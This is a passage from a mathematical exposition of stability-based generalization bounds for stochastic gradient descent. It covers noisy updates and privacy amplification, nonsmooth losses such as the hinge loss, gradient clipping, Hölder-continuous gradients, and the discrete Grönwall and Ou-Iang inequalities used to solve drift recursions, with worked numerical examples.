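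*Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference* (2025) uses this approach for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is SGD with Gaussian noise whose variance is proportional to the step size. This scaling makes the bound a constant times $\sqrt{\sum_t\eta_t}/n$. *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* (2025) obtains a bound of the same form for noisy updates on nonconvex losses.

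When the steps are nonexpansive one can go further. Suppose that a single hit pushes the runs $h=2G\eta$ apart and that $m$ noisy updates, including the one at the hit, remain before the end. Instead of giving both runs the same noise, shift the noise of one run at each update so that it closes $1/m$ of the original gap. Since ordinary steps never widen the gap, it is gone by the end. The price is $m$ shifts of size $h/m$, with a total KL divergence of at most

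$$m\cdot\frac{(h/m)^2}{2s^2}=\frac{h^2}{2ms^2}.$$

With $h=0.02$ and $s=0.01$, this is 2 if the hit comes at the last step, which is useless, but 0.0002 if it comes 10,000 steps earlier, which gives a bound of 0.01 on total variation. Later noise therefore covers up an old hit, whereas in the paired runs the same hit would count in full however old it was.

Researchers in differential privacy call this effect privacy amplification by iteration. An algorithm is differentially private with parameters $\alpha$ and $\tau$ if

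$$\Pr[A(S)\in E]\le e^{\alpha}\Pr[A(S')\in E]+\tau$$

for all neighbouring datasets and every set $E$ of outputs. For a loss in $[0,1]$ this implies uniform stability of at most $e^\alpha-1+\tau$, or about 0.105 for $\alpha=0.1$ and negligible $\tau$. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, summarize where this line of work stands. For noisy SGD with projection onto a bounded region, on smooth convex losses with bounded gradients, the privacy loss of the final iterate need not grow with the number of steps at all, a result they credit to Altschuler and colleagues (2024). The shifting argument makes this plausible. In a region of diameter $D$ the runs are never more than $D$ apart, so the analysis can ignore everything before the last $m$ steps and pay for a gap of $D$ once.

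*Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm* (2025) relaxes the smoothness assumption for noisy SGD on a bounded region. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) tracks the two output distributions explicitly in a continuous-time model. In that model, with shuffled data, the changed example is used at a uniformly random time, and the two distributions are identical until then.

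Noise does not reduce every distance between the runs, though. With the linear loss, the mean outputs in the running example stay 0.1 apart however much noise the algorithm adds, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is at least 0.1. The improvement to 0.022 depends on a test loss with a bounded range. Reducing the Wasserstein distance itself requires some mechanism that brings the runs closer together.

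Farghly and Rebeschini get such a pull from weight decay and a different pairing. With shared noise, their bound for losses that need not be convex grows steadily with time, so they use reflection coupling, which mirrors the noise of one run in the plane halfway between the two so that the runs tend to meet. In continuous time this gives a bound of order $1/n$ that does not grow with training time. However, the constants are a serious weakness. One of them is $\exp[2bG^2(\beta-\lambda)/\lambda^2]$, where $b$ is an inverse temperature that sets the noise level, $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay and $\beta$ is the smoothness of the loss without it. For $b=G=1$, $\beta=0.25$ and $\lambda=0.01$, it equals $e^{4800}$. The constants become polynomial only when $\lambda\ge\beta$.

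Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, organize such proofs differently. They first show that, on one dataset, the influence of the algorithm's starting point decays geometrically. Next they check that the iterates do not diverge. Finally, they compare the two datasets over a single step. For least squares with bounded data, the one-step difference is at most $2\eta R^2/n$ times $1+\|w\|$, where $R$ bounds the size of the data. The geometric decay then keeps the accumulated distance bounded for all time. The method gives results similar to those of Hardt and colleagues for strongly convex losses, and it extends to a class of nonconvex losses if the algorithm adds noise.

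*Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (2025) bounds the divergence between the distribution of the parameters at time $t$ and a fixed distribution that does not depend on the data, then derives the generalization gap from that bound. The proof does not use neighbouring datasets.

The divergence arguments do not help with plain SGD, because once the index sequence is fixed, the output on each dataset is a single point. Two different points have total variation distance 1, however close they are.

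## Nonsmooth convex losses: expanding the squared distance

Many common losses have kinks. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use for classification, is $f(w;(x,y))=\max(0,1-y\langle w,x\rangle)$ with labels $y=\pm1$. Its slope jumps where the margin $y\langle w,x\rangle$ equals 1, so it has no gradient there and SGD uses a subgradient instead. A subgradient of $f$ at $v$ is any vector $g$ with $f(u)\ge f(v)+\langle g,u-v\rangle$ for all $u$. For the hinge loss, it is $-yx$ when the margin is below 1, zero when the margin is above 1, and any vector on the line segment between those two when the margin equals 1.

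The gradient bound $G$ also holds for subgradients. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) includes the standard lemma that if a convex loss changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance, all its subgradients have norm at most $G$. If $g$ is a subgradient at $v$, moving a distance $s$ from $v$ in the direction of $g$ raises the loss by at least $s\|g\|$ and at most $sG$, so $\|g\| \le G$. This step must stay where the loss is defined, so Bassily and colleagues assume that the loss is defined slightly beyond the region where training takes place. Without that assumption, subgradients at the edge of the region can be arbitrarily large. For example, $-1000$ is a subgradient at 0 of a constant function on $[0,1]$.

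### How a shared example pushes the runs apart

Take the example $x=(0,1)$, $y=1$, whose hinge loss is $\max(0,1-w_2)$, and let $\eta=0.1$. Suppose the paired runs have reached $w=(0,\,0.99)$ and $w'=(0.1,\,1.01)$, and both now use this example. The subgradient is $(0,-1)$ at $w$ and $(0,0)$ at $w'$, so the first run moves to $(0,\,1.09)$ and the second stays where it is. The distance between them grows from 0.102 to 0.128, even though both runs used the same example. The same thing can happen at the next step if the next example's kink also passes between the two runs, nearly parallel to the line that joins them, so the distance may grow at every step.

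A smaller step size does not prevent this. If the runs are at $(0,1-s)$ and $(0,1+s)$, they are $2s$ apart before the step and $\eta-2s$ apart after it. For any fixed $\eta > 0$, the ratio of the second distance to the first grows without bound as $s$ shrinks to zero, so the stretch factor $c$ in Hardt and colleagues' growth recursion is infinite for the hinge loss.

The growth from ordinary steps can accumulate only in two or more dimensions, though. In one dimension, convexity makes the two runs move towards each other, relative to their midpoint, so an ordinary step can increase the distance between them only by overshooting. It leaves them at most $\max(\delta_t,2G\eta)$ apart, and a hit adds at most $2G\eta$. With a constant step size, the drift is therefore at most $2G\eta$ times the number of hits, the same bound as for smooth losses.

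### What the triangle inequality loses

Without nonexpansive steps, the triangle inequality gives the same bound for every step, hit or not:

$$\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t+\eta\|g_t-g'_t\|\le\delta_t+2G\eta,$$

where $g_t$ and $g'_t$ are the subgradients that the two runs use. Summing gives $\delta_T\le2G\eta T$. The number of examples $n$ has disappeared, so more data would not help at all.

Equality would require $g_t-g'_t$ to point in exactly the opposite direction to $w_t-w'_t$, so that the updates drive the runs straight apart. At an ordinary step this cannot happen with a convex loss. Write the subgradient inequality at two points $u$ and $v$, with subgradients $g_u$ and $g_v$:

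$$f(u)\ge f(v)+\langle g_v,u-v\rangle,\qquad f(v)\ge f(u)+\langle g_u,v-u\rangle.$$

Adding them cancels the function values and leaves

$$\langle g_u-g_v,\,u-v\rangle\ge0.$$

This property is called monotonicity. In the worst case it allows, the difference between the two updates is perpendicular to the difference between the iterates, and the new distance is $\sqrt{\delta_t^2+4G^2\eta^2}$ by Pythagoras. For $\delta_t=1$, $G=1$ and $\eta=0.001$, the distance then grows by about 0.000002 in one step, whereas the triangle inequality allows it to grow by 0.002. The proof has to work with squared distances to use monotonicity, because the sign of the inner product appears only in their expansion.

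### One step, line by line

Bassily and colleagues do this for any two sequences of convex losses in their Lemma 3.1. The lemma is still the usual starting point. Shin and Park's 2026 summary of known rates takes its nonsmooth entries from the same paper.

Let $f_t$ and $f'_t$ be the losses that the two runs use at step $t$, and write $d_t=w_t-w'_t$. Projection onto a convex set does not increase distances, so we can drop it and expand the square:

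$$\begin{aligned}\delta_{t+1}^2&\le\|d_t-\eta_t(g_t-g'_t)\|^2\\&=\delta_t^2+\eta_t^2\|g_t-g'_t\|^2-2\eta_t\langle g_t-g'_t,\,d_t\rangle.\end{aligned}$$

(The published proof has an equals sign where the projection disappears. It should be "$\le$", and nothing later depends on it.)

The middle term is at most $4G^2\eta_t^2$, since each subgradient has norm at most $G$. The last term, the cross term, mixes two effects: the runs are at different points, and they may be using different losses. To separate them, let $h_t$ be a subgradient of the second run's loss $f'_t$ at the first run's position $w_t$. Then

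$$-2\eta_t\langle g_t-g'_t,\,d_t\rangle=-2\eta_t\langle h_t-g'_t,\,d_t\rangle-2\eta_t\langle g_t-h_t,\,d_t\rangle.$$

In the first part, $h_t$ and $g'_t$ are subgradients of the same convex function at $w_t$ and $w'_t$. By monotonicity the inner product is at least zero, so this part can only reduce the distance, and we drop it. In the second part, $g_t$ and $h_t$ belong to different losses at the same point. Nothing fixes the sign here, so we use Cauchy-Schwarz. If $\|g_t-h_t\|\le a_t$, this part is at most $2\eta_ta_t\delta_t$. Altogether,

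$$\delta_{t+1}^2\le\delta_t^2+4G^2\eta_t^2+2\eta_ta_t\delta_t.$$

Since $h_t$ appears only in the proof, we may choose it to be any subgradient of $f'_t$ at $w_t$. When the two losses coincide, we choose $h_t=g_t$, so $a_t$ is zero regardless of which subgradient the algorithm picks at a kink.

The term $4G^2\eta_t^2$ is new at ordinary steps because nonsmooth losses lack co-coercivity. For smooth losses, co-coercivity makes the inner product at least $\frac1\beta\|g_t-g'_t\|^2$ at these steps, which cancels $\eta_t^2\|g_t-g'_t\|^2$ when $\eta_t\le2/\beta$. Without smoothness, we know only that the inner product is nonnegative, so the square remains. At a hit, $a_t=2G$ and the right-hand side is $(\delta_t+2G\eta_t)^2$, the square of the triangle-inequality bound, as in the smooth case.

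### Adding up

Telescoping the squares from $\delta_0=0$ gives

$$\delta_T^2\le4G^2\sum_{t<T}\eta_t^2+2\sum_{t<T}\eta_ta_t\delta_t.$$

This holds for each pair of runs, before any averaging. The unknown $\delta_t$ still appear on the right, so bounding the drift takes a separate argument to remove them. But the first sum already shows how much a kink in the loss can increase the bound. In the running example from the previous section ($G=1$, $\eta=0.01$, $T=50{,}000$, $n=10{,}000$), it equals 20, and its square root is about 4.5, compared with a bound of 0.1 for smooth losses.

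Both sums can start at the first hit, $t_0$, because the runs are identical until then. The cross term at $t_0$ is zero because $\delta_{t_0}=0$, so the first hit contributes only $4G^2\eta_{t_0}^2$.

The quantity $a_t$ is the only place where the sampling rule matters. The last column below gives $\sum_t\eta a_t$ in the running example.

| Update rule | $a_t$ | $\sum_t\eta a_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch | $2G/n$ at every step | 0.1 |
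| One example, with replacement | $2G$ at a hit, otherwise 0 | 0.1 on average |
| One example, fixed order | $2G$ once per pass, otherwise 0 | 0.1 |
| Batches of 100, averaged | $2G/100$ at a hit, otherwise 0 | 0.1 on average |

For the full batch, $f_t=F_S$ and $f'_t=F_{S'}$ at every step. Any subgradient of an average of finite convex losses is an average of subgradients of the individual losses. So we can build $h_t$ from the same individual subgradients as $g_t$, except for the changed example's subgradient, which has weight $1/n$.

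With replacement, each step is a hit with probability $1/n$, independently of the past and therefore of the current drift $\delta_t$, so $\mathbb{E}[a_t\delta_t]=\frac{2G}n\mathbb{E}\,\delta_t$. (Bassily and colleagues' text misprints the hit probability as $1-1/n$, but their later formulas use $1/n$.) Reshuffled data lack this independence, so, as in the smooth case, one should solve the inequality for a fixed order and then average over orders.

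For a fixed order, the hits come at known times, $n$ steps apart. If the step sizes never increase, the step size at any hit after the first is at most the average over the $n$ steps ending with that hit. The step sizes at these hits therefore add up to at most $\frac1n\sum_t\eta_t$, wherever the changed example stands in the order. Many real schedules begin with a warm-up phase in which the step size rises, so this comparison fails for them. The step size at each hit can then be bounded by the largest step size instead.

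### When only the first step differs

The difference between the two routes is clearest when there is a single hit and it comes first. Suppose SGD makes one pass through $n=10{,}000$ examples in a fixed order, with $G=1$ and $\eta=0.001$, and the changed example is the first. From the second step on, both runs use the same losses and $a_t=0$. The sum with the unknown drifts then disappears and nothing is left to solve:

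$$\delta_T\le2G\eta\sqrt T=0.2.$$

The triangle inequality bounds the drift by $2G\eta T=20$. If the losses were $\beta$-smooth with $\beta\le2/\eta$, the drift would be at most $2G\eta=0.002$. The bound from expanding the squared distance lies between these two, a factor of $\sqrt T=100$ from each.

In the worst case, kinks line up badly enough that the bound of 0.2 is tight up to a constant factor. Bassily and colleagues prove lower bounds of the same order in high dimensions. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) shows that a term of order $\eta\sqrt T$ can appear in the excess risk itself from the second pass onward.

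### Which updates keep the cross term harmless

The proof uses convexity only to make an inner product nonnegative, so it sometimes works even when individual losses are not convex. The inner product is linear in the gradients, so under sampling with replacement we can average it over the random index before checking its sign. The averaged inner product contains subgradients of the whole training loss, so only that loss has to be convex. Lei and Ying (2020) use this for smooth losses in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They apply it to training a classifier to rank positive examples above negative ones, where a single example's loss may be nonconvex even though the expected loss is convex. A proof based on the triangle inequality cannot average this way because norms are not linear.

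In other cases convexity of every loss is not enough, because the algorithm transforms the gradients before it uses them. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than some limit, is a common example. Take the convex, smooth loss

$$f(w)=(2w_1+w_2)^2+w_2.$$

A convex loss can have gradient $(0,1)$ at the origin and $(4,3)$ at the point $(0,1)$. The inner product of the gradient difference, $(4,2)$, with the difference of the points is 2, and monotonicity requires it to be nonnegative. Clipping the gradients to length 1 leaves the first unchanged but shortens the second to $(0.8,0.6)$. The gradient difference becomes $(0.8,-0.4)$, and the inner product becomes $-0.4$. A clipped step with $\eta=0.1$ therefore increases the distance between the points from 1 to 1.043. At distance 1, a kink adds an amount of order $\eta^2$ to the distance, while clipping here adds about $0.4\eta$,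 so using smaller steps helps much less with clipping than with a kink.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dangerous Liaisons of Convex Learning and Non-Affine Aggregation* that, in two or more dimensions, the only rules for combining gradients that preserve monotonicity for all convex losses are sums with fixed nonnegative weights, plus possibly a fixed vector. They show that if changing one input gradient from $v$ to $u$ does not move the output in the direction of $u-v$, one can construct a quadratic loss, as in the clipping example, for which monotonicity fails. The theorem rules out a general monotonicity guarantee for per-example clipping, for updates that keep only the signs of gradients, and for adaptive scaling as in Adam.

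Such rules can still preserve monotonicity for some losses. Boudou and colleagues show that averaging each coordinate after discarding its largest and smallest values does so when the loss is a sum of one-coordinate functions. Per-example clipping also does so for linear models with a hinge or logistic loss. Each gradient is then a multiple of the input $x$, and the multiple never decreases as $\langle w,x\rangle$ increases. Clipping limits the size of the multiple but keeps this property, so the clipped gradient is still monotone in $w$.

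### Between a kink and a smooth curve

Lei and Ying also treat losses whose gradients are continuous but can change very fast. They assume that for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\|\nabla f(u;z)-\nabla f(v;z)\|\le H\|u-v\|^\alpha,$$

a condition called Hölder continuity. With $\alpha=1$ it is smoothness. With $\alpha=0$ it says only that any two subgradients of the same loss differ by at most $H$, which covers the hinge loss. In general $H=2G$ in that case, but for the hinge loss both subgradients lie between 0 and $-yx$, so $H=G$. An ordinary step on the hinge loss therefore adds at most $G^2\eta^2$ to the squared drift, a quarter of the general bound. Raising the hinge loss to a power $q$ between 1 and 2 gives $\alpha=q-1$.

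The one-step bound follows from a weaker form of co-coercivity. Let $r$ be the norm of the difference between the two gradients. The argument from the smooth case, with the length of the auxiliary step adjusted to the new condition, gives for $\alpha>0$

$$\langle\nabla f(u)-\nabla f(v),\,u-v\rangle\ge\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}H^{-1/\alpha}\,r^{1+1/\alpha}.$$

In the expansion of the square, an ordinary step then adds at most

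$$\eta^2r^2-\frac{4\alpha\eta}{1+\alpha}H^{-1/\alpha}\,r^{1+1/\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha<1$ the power $1+1/\alpha$ is greater than 2. So the subtracted term wins when $r$ is large, and the first term wins when $r$ is small. We don't know $r$, but we can take the worst value. Setting the derivative to zero gives $r^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}=\eta H^{1/\alpha}/2$, and substituting this back gives

$$\delta_{t+1}^2\le\delta_t^2+\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\big(2^{-\alpha}H\big)^{2/(1-\alpha)}\,\eta_t^{2/(1-\alpha)}.$$

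Lei and Ying prove this lemma with Young's inequality. Summing it over the steps adds a term of order $\sum_t\eta_t^{2/(1-\alpha)}$ to their bound on the mean squared drift, where the mean is over datasets and the replaced example. For $H=1$ and the running example's step size and number of steps, the square root of that sum, with its constant, is as follows.

| $\alpha$ | Drift that ordinary steps can add |
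|---|---|
| 0 (hinge loss) | 2.2 |
| 1/4 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0065 |
| 3/4 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 (smooth) | 0 |

Once $\alpha$ reaches $1/2$, the extra drift is small compared with the 0.1 from the hits. The rates have the same threshold. With $n$ steps of size $1/\sqrt n$, the squared drift from the hits is of order $1/n$, and the extra term is of order $n^{-\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$, which is at most order $1/n$ exactly when $\alpha\ge1/2$. So Lei and Ying need only about $n$ steps to reach an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$ when $\alpha\ge1/2$, but about $n^2$ steps for the hinge loss.

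Work on privacy uses the same intermediate condition, Hölder continuity. *Differentially Private SGD with Non-Smooth Losses* (2021) bounds argument stability under it, and *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (2024) shows that it is enough for the privacy loss of noisy full-batch gradient descent to level off over time.

Because the drift bound depends so strongly on how sharp the corner is, one can also smooth the loss slightly before training. For the hinge loss with inputs of length at most 1, this means replacing the corner between margins $1-\eta/2$ and 1 with the parabola $(1-y\langle w,x\rangle)^2/\eta$, and lowering the loss by $\eta/4$ at smaller margins so that the pieces meet. The new loss is $2/\eta$-smooth, which is just smooth enough for a step of size $\eta$ to be nonexpansive. In the running example, the drift bound returns to 0.1 and the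 loss changes by at most 0.0025. The two losses have different gradients only when a margin falls in a band of width 0.005, so the worst case for the original hinge loss depends on runs that keep landing very close to a kink.

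## Solving the inequalities that the recursion leaves

The one-step bound leaves unknown drifts on the right-hand side. If the proof bounds the distance itself, they appear linearly. If it bounds the squared distance, as for nonsmooth losses, the left side contains $\delta_t^2$ and the right side contains earlier drifts to the first power. Each kind of inequality has a standard solution, but the constants depend on the method.

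### Linear recursions

Suppose that nonnegative numbers $u_t$ satisfy

$$u_{t+1}\le(1+r_t)u_t+c_t,$$

where $1+r_t>0$ is the factor by which a step can stretch what is already there and $c_t\ge0$ is what it adds. Let $P_t=\prod_{s<t}(1+r_s)$ be the total stretch before step $t$ and divide by $P_{t+1}$:

$$\frac{u_{t+1}}{P_{t+1}}\le\frac{u_t}{P_t}+\frac{c_t}{P_{t+1}}.$$

This telescopes. Multiplying the sum by $P_T$ gives

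$$u_T\le u_0\prod_{t<T}(1+r_t)+\sum_{t<T}c_t\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(1+r_s).$$

Each added term is multiplied only by the factors of later steps. Setting $r_t=0$ gives the plain sum for smooth convex losses, and setting $r_t=-\eta\lambda$ gives the geometric sum for strongly convex ones. Positive $r_t$ arise when a step can push two points apart in proportion to their distance.

Since $1+x\le e^x$, we can replace the products by exponentials:

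$$u_T\le u_0\,e^{\sum_{t<T}r_t}+\sum_{t<T}c_t\,e^{\sum_{s=t+1}^{T-1}r_s}.$$

For constant $r>0$ and $c$, and $u_0=0$, the product form is at most $\frac cr\big((1+r)^T-1\big)$ and hence at most $\frac cr(e^{rT}-1)$. With $r=0.01$, $c=0.001$ and $T=100$, these bounds are 0.170 and 0.172, so the exponential bound is only slightly looser when $r$ is small.

This result is the discrete Grönwall inequality. According to *Calculus of Variations on Time Scales and Discrete Fractional Calculus* (2010), Grönwall discovered the continuous version in 1919, and the discrete version seems to have first appeared in Mikeladze's work in 1935. Numerical analysts use the discrete version to bound how errors build up when a computer solves a differential equation step by step, which is much the same problem as bounding drift.

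The first step and the case of no growth are worth checking before borrowing the lemma, because two published versions have errors there. *A regularization method for the parameter estimation problem in ordinary differential equations* (2018) starts its recursion at index 0 but its sums at index 1, so the printed bound omits the first step and gives a drift of zero if the only hit comes then. *Randomised one-step time integration methods for deterministic operator differential equations* (2021) has a version for constant coefficients with the factor $(e^{rT}-1)/r$, which it sets to 0 when $r=0$. The correct value is $T$, the limit as $r$ approaches 0. The same paper's version for varying coefficients multiplies every addition by the growth of the whole run, which is simpler but gives 0.272 in the example above.

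Sometimes the inequality arrives already summed, as $u_t\le a+\sum_{s<t}(r_su_s+c_s)$. *Asymptotic stability of controlled differential equations. Part I* (2019) reduces this to the one-step form. Call the right-hand side $S_t$. Then $u_t\le S_t$, and so

$$S_{t+1}=S_t+r_tu_t+c_t\le(1+r_t)S_t+c_t.$$

This replaces $u_t$ by something larger, so it needs $r_t\ge0$. If the steps contract, we have to apply the contraction at each step, before summing.

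### When the square is on the left

The squared recursion for nonsmooth losses leaves an inequality of the form

$$\delta_t^2\le A_t+2\sum_{s<t}b_s\delta_s,\qquad A_t\text{ nondecreasing},\quad b_s\ge0.$$

There, $A_t=4G^2\sum_{s<t}\eta_s^2$ and $b_s=\eta_sa_s$, where $a_s$ bounds the difference between the two runs' subgradients at the same point. Write $A=A_T$ and $B=\sum_{s<T}b_s$. Three arguments bound $\delta_T$ in terms of $A$ and $B$.

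**Running maximum.** Let $M$ be the largest of $\delta_0,\dots,\delta_T$, and suppose that it occurs at time $m$. Every drift on the right is at most $M$, so the inequality at time $m$ gives

$$M^2\le A+2BM.$$

Completing the square gives $(M-B)^2\le A+B^2$, and therefore

$$\delta_T\le M\le B+\sqrt{A+B^2}\le\sqrt A+2B.$$

Bassily and colleagues prove their main lemma this way, by induction. Their displayed claim mistakenly includes an extra factor $\delta_s in its last sum, and in the case where $\delta_{t+1}$ is at most the largest earlier drift, they mistakenly write that $\delta_{t+1}$ is at most $\delta_t$. Neither slip affects the result, because the bound for any earlier time is at most the bound for time $t+1$.

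Schmidt, Le Roux and Bach use the middle expression, $B+\sqrt{A+B^2}$, in *Convergence Rates of Inexact Proximal-Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization* (2011) to bound the distance from an iterate to the minimizer when each gradient contains an error. Their sum runs through the current time because the error at a step multiplies the distance after that step. The bound can be exact in that setting. For example, $u^2\le2bu$ allows $u=2b$, which the formula gives for $A=0$ and $B=b$.

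**Comparison.** In the stability inequality the sum stops before the current time, and this allows a smaller constant. Fix $T$ and define

$$R_t=A+2\sum_{s<t}b_s\delta_s.$$

Since $A_t\le A$, we have $\delta_t^2\le R_t$. Then

$$R_{t+1}=R_t+2b_t\delta_t\le R_t+2b_t\sqrt{R_t}\le\big(\sqrt{R_t}+b_t\big)^2.$$

Taking square roots gives $\sqrt{R_{t+1}}\le\sqrt{R_t}+b_t$, which telescopes from $R_0=A$ to

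$$\delta_T\le\sqrt{R_T}\le\sqrt A+B.$$

This is a discrete form of the Ou-Iang inequality. Cheung and Tseng (2006) state the original in *Some New Discrete Nonlinear Delay Inequalities and Application to Discrete Delay Equations*: if $u(x)^2\le c^2+2\int_0^xf(s)u(s)\,ds$ with $c$ and $f$ nonnegative, then $u(x)\le c+\int_0^xf(s)\,ds$. Ou-Iang proved it in 1957 to show that solutions of certain second-order differential equations stay bounded. The constant is the best possible for the continuous inequality, since $u(x)=c+\int_0^xf(s)\,ds$ satisfies the hypothesis with equality.

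Cheung and Tseng's discrete theorem contains the bound $\sqrt A+B$ as a special case, with a nondecreasing $A_t$ as here. It also allows an additional term in $\delta_s^2$ on the right, which covers steps that stretch distances as well as adding to them. Pachpatte (1998), in *Inequalities Related to a Certain Inequality Used in the Theory*, takes the same square-root step in the form

$$\sqrt{R_{t+1}}-\sqrt{R_t}=\frac{R_{t+1}-R_t}{\sqrt{R_{t+1}}+\sqrt{R_t}}\le\frac{R_{t+1}-R_t}{2\sqrt{R_t}}.$$

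The division requires $R_t>0$, so Pachpatte first assumes a positive starting value and then lets it tend to zero. Bounding $R_{t+1}$ by a perfect square avoids this limiting argument.

**Weighted inequality.** We can also turn the first power into a square and use the linear lemma. For any numbers $b$ and $\delta$,

$$2b\delta\le\frac{\delta^2}T+Tb^2,$$

because the difference between the two sides is $(\delta/\sqrt T-\sqrt T\,b)^2$. This is a case of Young's inequality. Applying it to every term of the sum gives

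$$\delta_t^2\le A+T\sum_{s<T}b_s^2+\frac1T\sum_{s<t}\delta_s^2.$$

This is a linear inequality for $\delta_t^2$, with growth $1/T$ per step. Since $(1+1/T)^T\le e$,

$$\delta_T\le\sqrt e\,\Big(A+T\sum_{s<T}b_s^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

When all the $b_s$ are equal, $T\sum b_s^2=B^2$.

### The three solutions on one example

Take full-batch descent with $G=1$, $\eta=0.001$, $T=10{,}000$ and $n=1{,}000$. Here $a_t=2G/n=0.002$ at every step, so $A=0.04$, $\sqrt A=0.2$ and $B=0.02$.

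| Argument | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Running maximum | $\sqrt A+2B$ | 0.24 |
| Running maximum, root not split | $B+\sqrt{A+B^2}$ | 0.221 |
| Comparison | $\sqrt A+B$ | 0.22 |
| Weighted inequality | $\sqrt{e(A+B^2)}$ | 0.33 |

Most of the looseness in the running-maximum bound here comes from splitting the square root at the end. When $B$ is much larger than $\sqrt A$, though, the split adds little, because the bound is close to $2B$ with or without it, while the comparison bound is close to $B$.

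Iterating the one-step bound with equality at every step gives a drift of 0.2135. The comparison argument gives a slightly larger value because it uses the final value $A$ from the start, while the true $A_t$ grows gradually.

The weighted inequality does badly mainly because of its weight. In the one-step recursion we can use $2b\delta\le\theta\delta^2/T+Tb^2/\theta$ instead, for any $\theta>0$. With constant steps, the product-and-sum solution then gives

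$$\delta_T^2\le\frac{e^\theta-1}\theta\Big(A+\frac{B^2}\theta\Big).$$

At $\theta=1$ this is 0.26, because additions made late in training have little time to grow. At $\theta=0.14$ it is 0.2145, better than the comparison bound. But the best $\theta$ depends on the ratio of $B$ to $\sqrt A$, and for large $B$ no $\theta$ does as well as the comparison bound. For most proofs, $\sqrt A+B$ is the simplest bound that is close to the true value.

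With single-example SGD, $b_s$ is zero except at hits, so spreading the growth evenly over all steps in the weighted inequality makes the bound far too loose. For example, with $G=1$, $\eta=0.01$, $T=50{,}000$ and five hits, $B^2=0.01$ but $T\sum b_s^2=100$. Putting the weight only on the hits avoids this, as does averaging over the sampling before solving.

### Taking expectations before solving

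Solving the inequality for each fixed sequence of indices and averaging afterwards is the simplest approach. For sampling with replacement, $B$ is at most $2G$ times the sum of the step sizes at hits, so

$$\mathbb E\,\delta_T\le2G\Big(\sum_{t<T}\eta_t^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac{2G}n\sum_{t<T}\eta_t.$$

If we average the one-step bound first, we get

$$\mathbb E\,\delta_{t+1}^2\le\mathbb E\,\delta_t^2+4G^2\eta_t^2+\frac{4G\eta_t}n\,\mathbb E\,\delta_t.$$

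This contains two different unknowns, the mean drift and the mean squared drift. Cauchy-Schwarz, applied to $\delta_t$ and the constant 1, gives $\mathbb E\,\delta_t\le D_t$, where $D_t=(\mathbb E\,\delta_t^2)^{1/2}$ is the root-mean-square drift. Hence

$$D_{t+1}^2\le D_t^2+4G^2\eta_t^2+\frac{4G\eta_t}nD_t,$$

and the comparison argument gives the same bound as before, now for $D_T$ instead of $\mathbb E\,\delta_T$. This is a stronger statement, since $D_T\ge\mathbb E\,\delta_T$. For example, it implies that the drift exceeds ten times the bound with probability at most 1/100, where Markov's inequality for the mean gives only 1/10.

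The running-maximum argument also works here, but only on a sequence of numbers such as $D_t$ or $\mathbb E\,\delta_t$. We can't pick the time of the largest drift inside the expectation, because that time varies from run to run.

For smooth losses, averaging first gives a larger bound than solving run by run. Only hits add to the squared drift, so $A=\frac{4G^2}n\sum\eta_t^2$. With $n=10{,}000$, $G=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and $T=50{,}000$, averaging first gives $0.045+0.1=0.145$, while solving run by run bounds the mean drift by 0.1. Part of the difference arises because the number of hits varies, which makes the root-mean-square drift larger than the mean. For the linear loss that makes the smooth bound exact, the root-mean-square drift is 0.110.

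Some proofs have to average first, such as the one by Lei and Ying for smooth losses that are convex only on average. An ordinary step can stretch the squared distance by a factor of $1+\beta^2\eta_t^2$. With $C=\prod_{t<T}(1+\beta^2\eta_t^2)$, their bound is

$$D_T\le4GC\sum_{t<T}\frac{\eta_t}n+2G\Big(C\sum_{t<T}\frac{\eta_t^2}n\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The comparison argument improves this. Dividing the squared drift by the stretch so far, as in the proof of the linear lemma, and then taking square roots gives

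$$D_T\le2G\sqrt C\,\bigg[\sum_{t<T}\frac{\eta_t}n+\Big(\sum_{t<T}\frac{\eta_t^2}n\Big)^{1/2}\bigg].$$

With $\beta=1/4$ and the same numbers as before, $C=1.37$, and the bound falls from 0.33 to 0.17.

For smooth convex losses Lei and Ying use a weighted inequality, and they put the weight on the hits. At a hit,

$$(\delta_t+2G\eta_t)^2\le(1+p)\delta_t^2+\Big(1+\frac1p\Big)4G^2\eta_t^2$$

for any $p>0$. A hit has probability $1/n$, so the expected squared drift grows by a factor of at most $1+p/n$ per step. Choosing $p=n/T$ keeps the total growth below $e$ and gives

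$$D_T^2\le e\Big(1+\frac Tn\Big)\frac{4G^2}n\sum_{t<T}\eta_t^2.$$

In the example this gives a drift of 0.18, which is worse than 0.145. The advantage is that only squares remain, so a proof can keep the actual squared gradient at a hit, instead of replacing it with $G^2$, and average it over the data.

### The bounds for full-batch descent and SGD

With a constant step size, the comparison argument gives one bound for all three update rules:

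$$\delta_T\le2G\eta\Big(\sqrt T+\frac Tn\Big).$$

The drift bound holds with certainty for full-batch descent and for any fixed order, and in expectation for sampling with replacement. Multiplying it by $G$ bounds the change in loss. If training stays in a ball of radius $R$, the drift is also at most $2R$. Bassily and colleagues prove bounds of the same orders with larger constants.

| Update rule | Theorem in Bassily and colleagues | Their bound |
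|---|---|---|
| Full batch | 3.2 | $4G\eta(\sqrt T+T/n)$ |
| One example, with replacement (expected drift) | 3.3 | $4G\eta(\sqrt T+T/n)$ |
| One example, fixed order | 3.4 | $2G\eta(\sqrt T+2T/n)$ |

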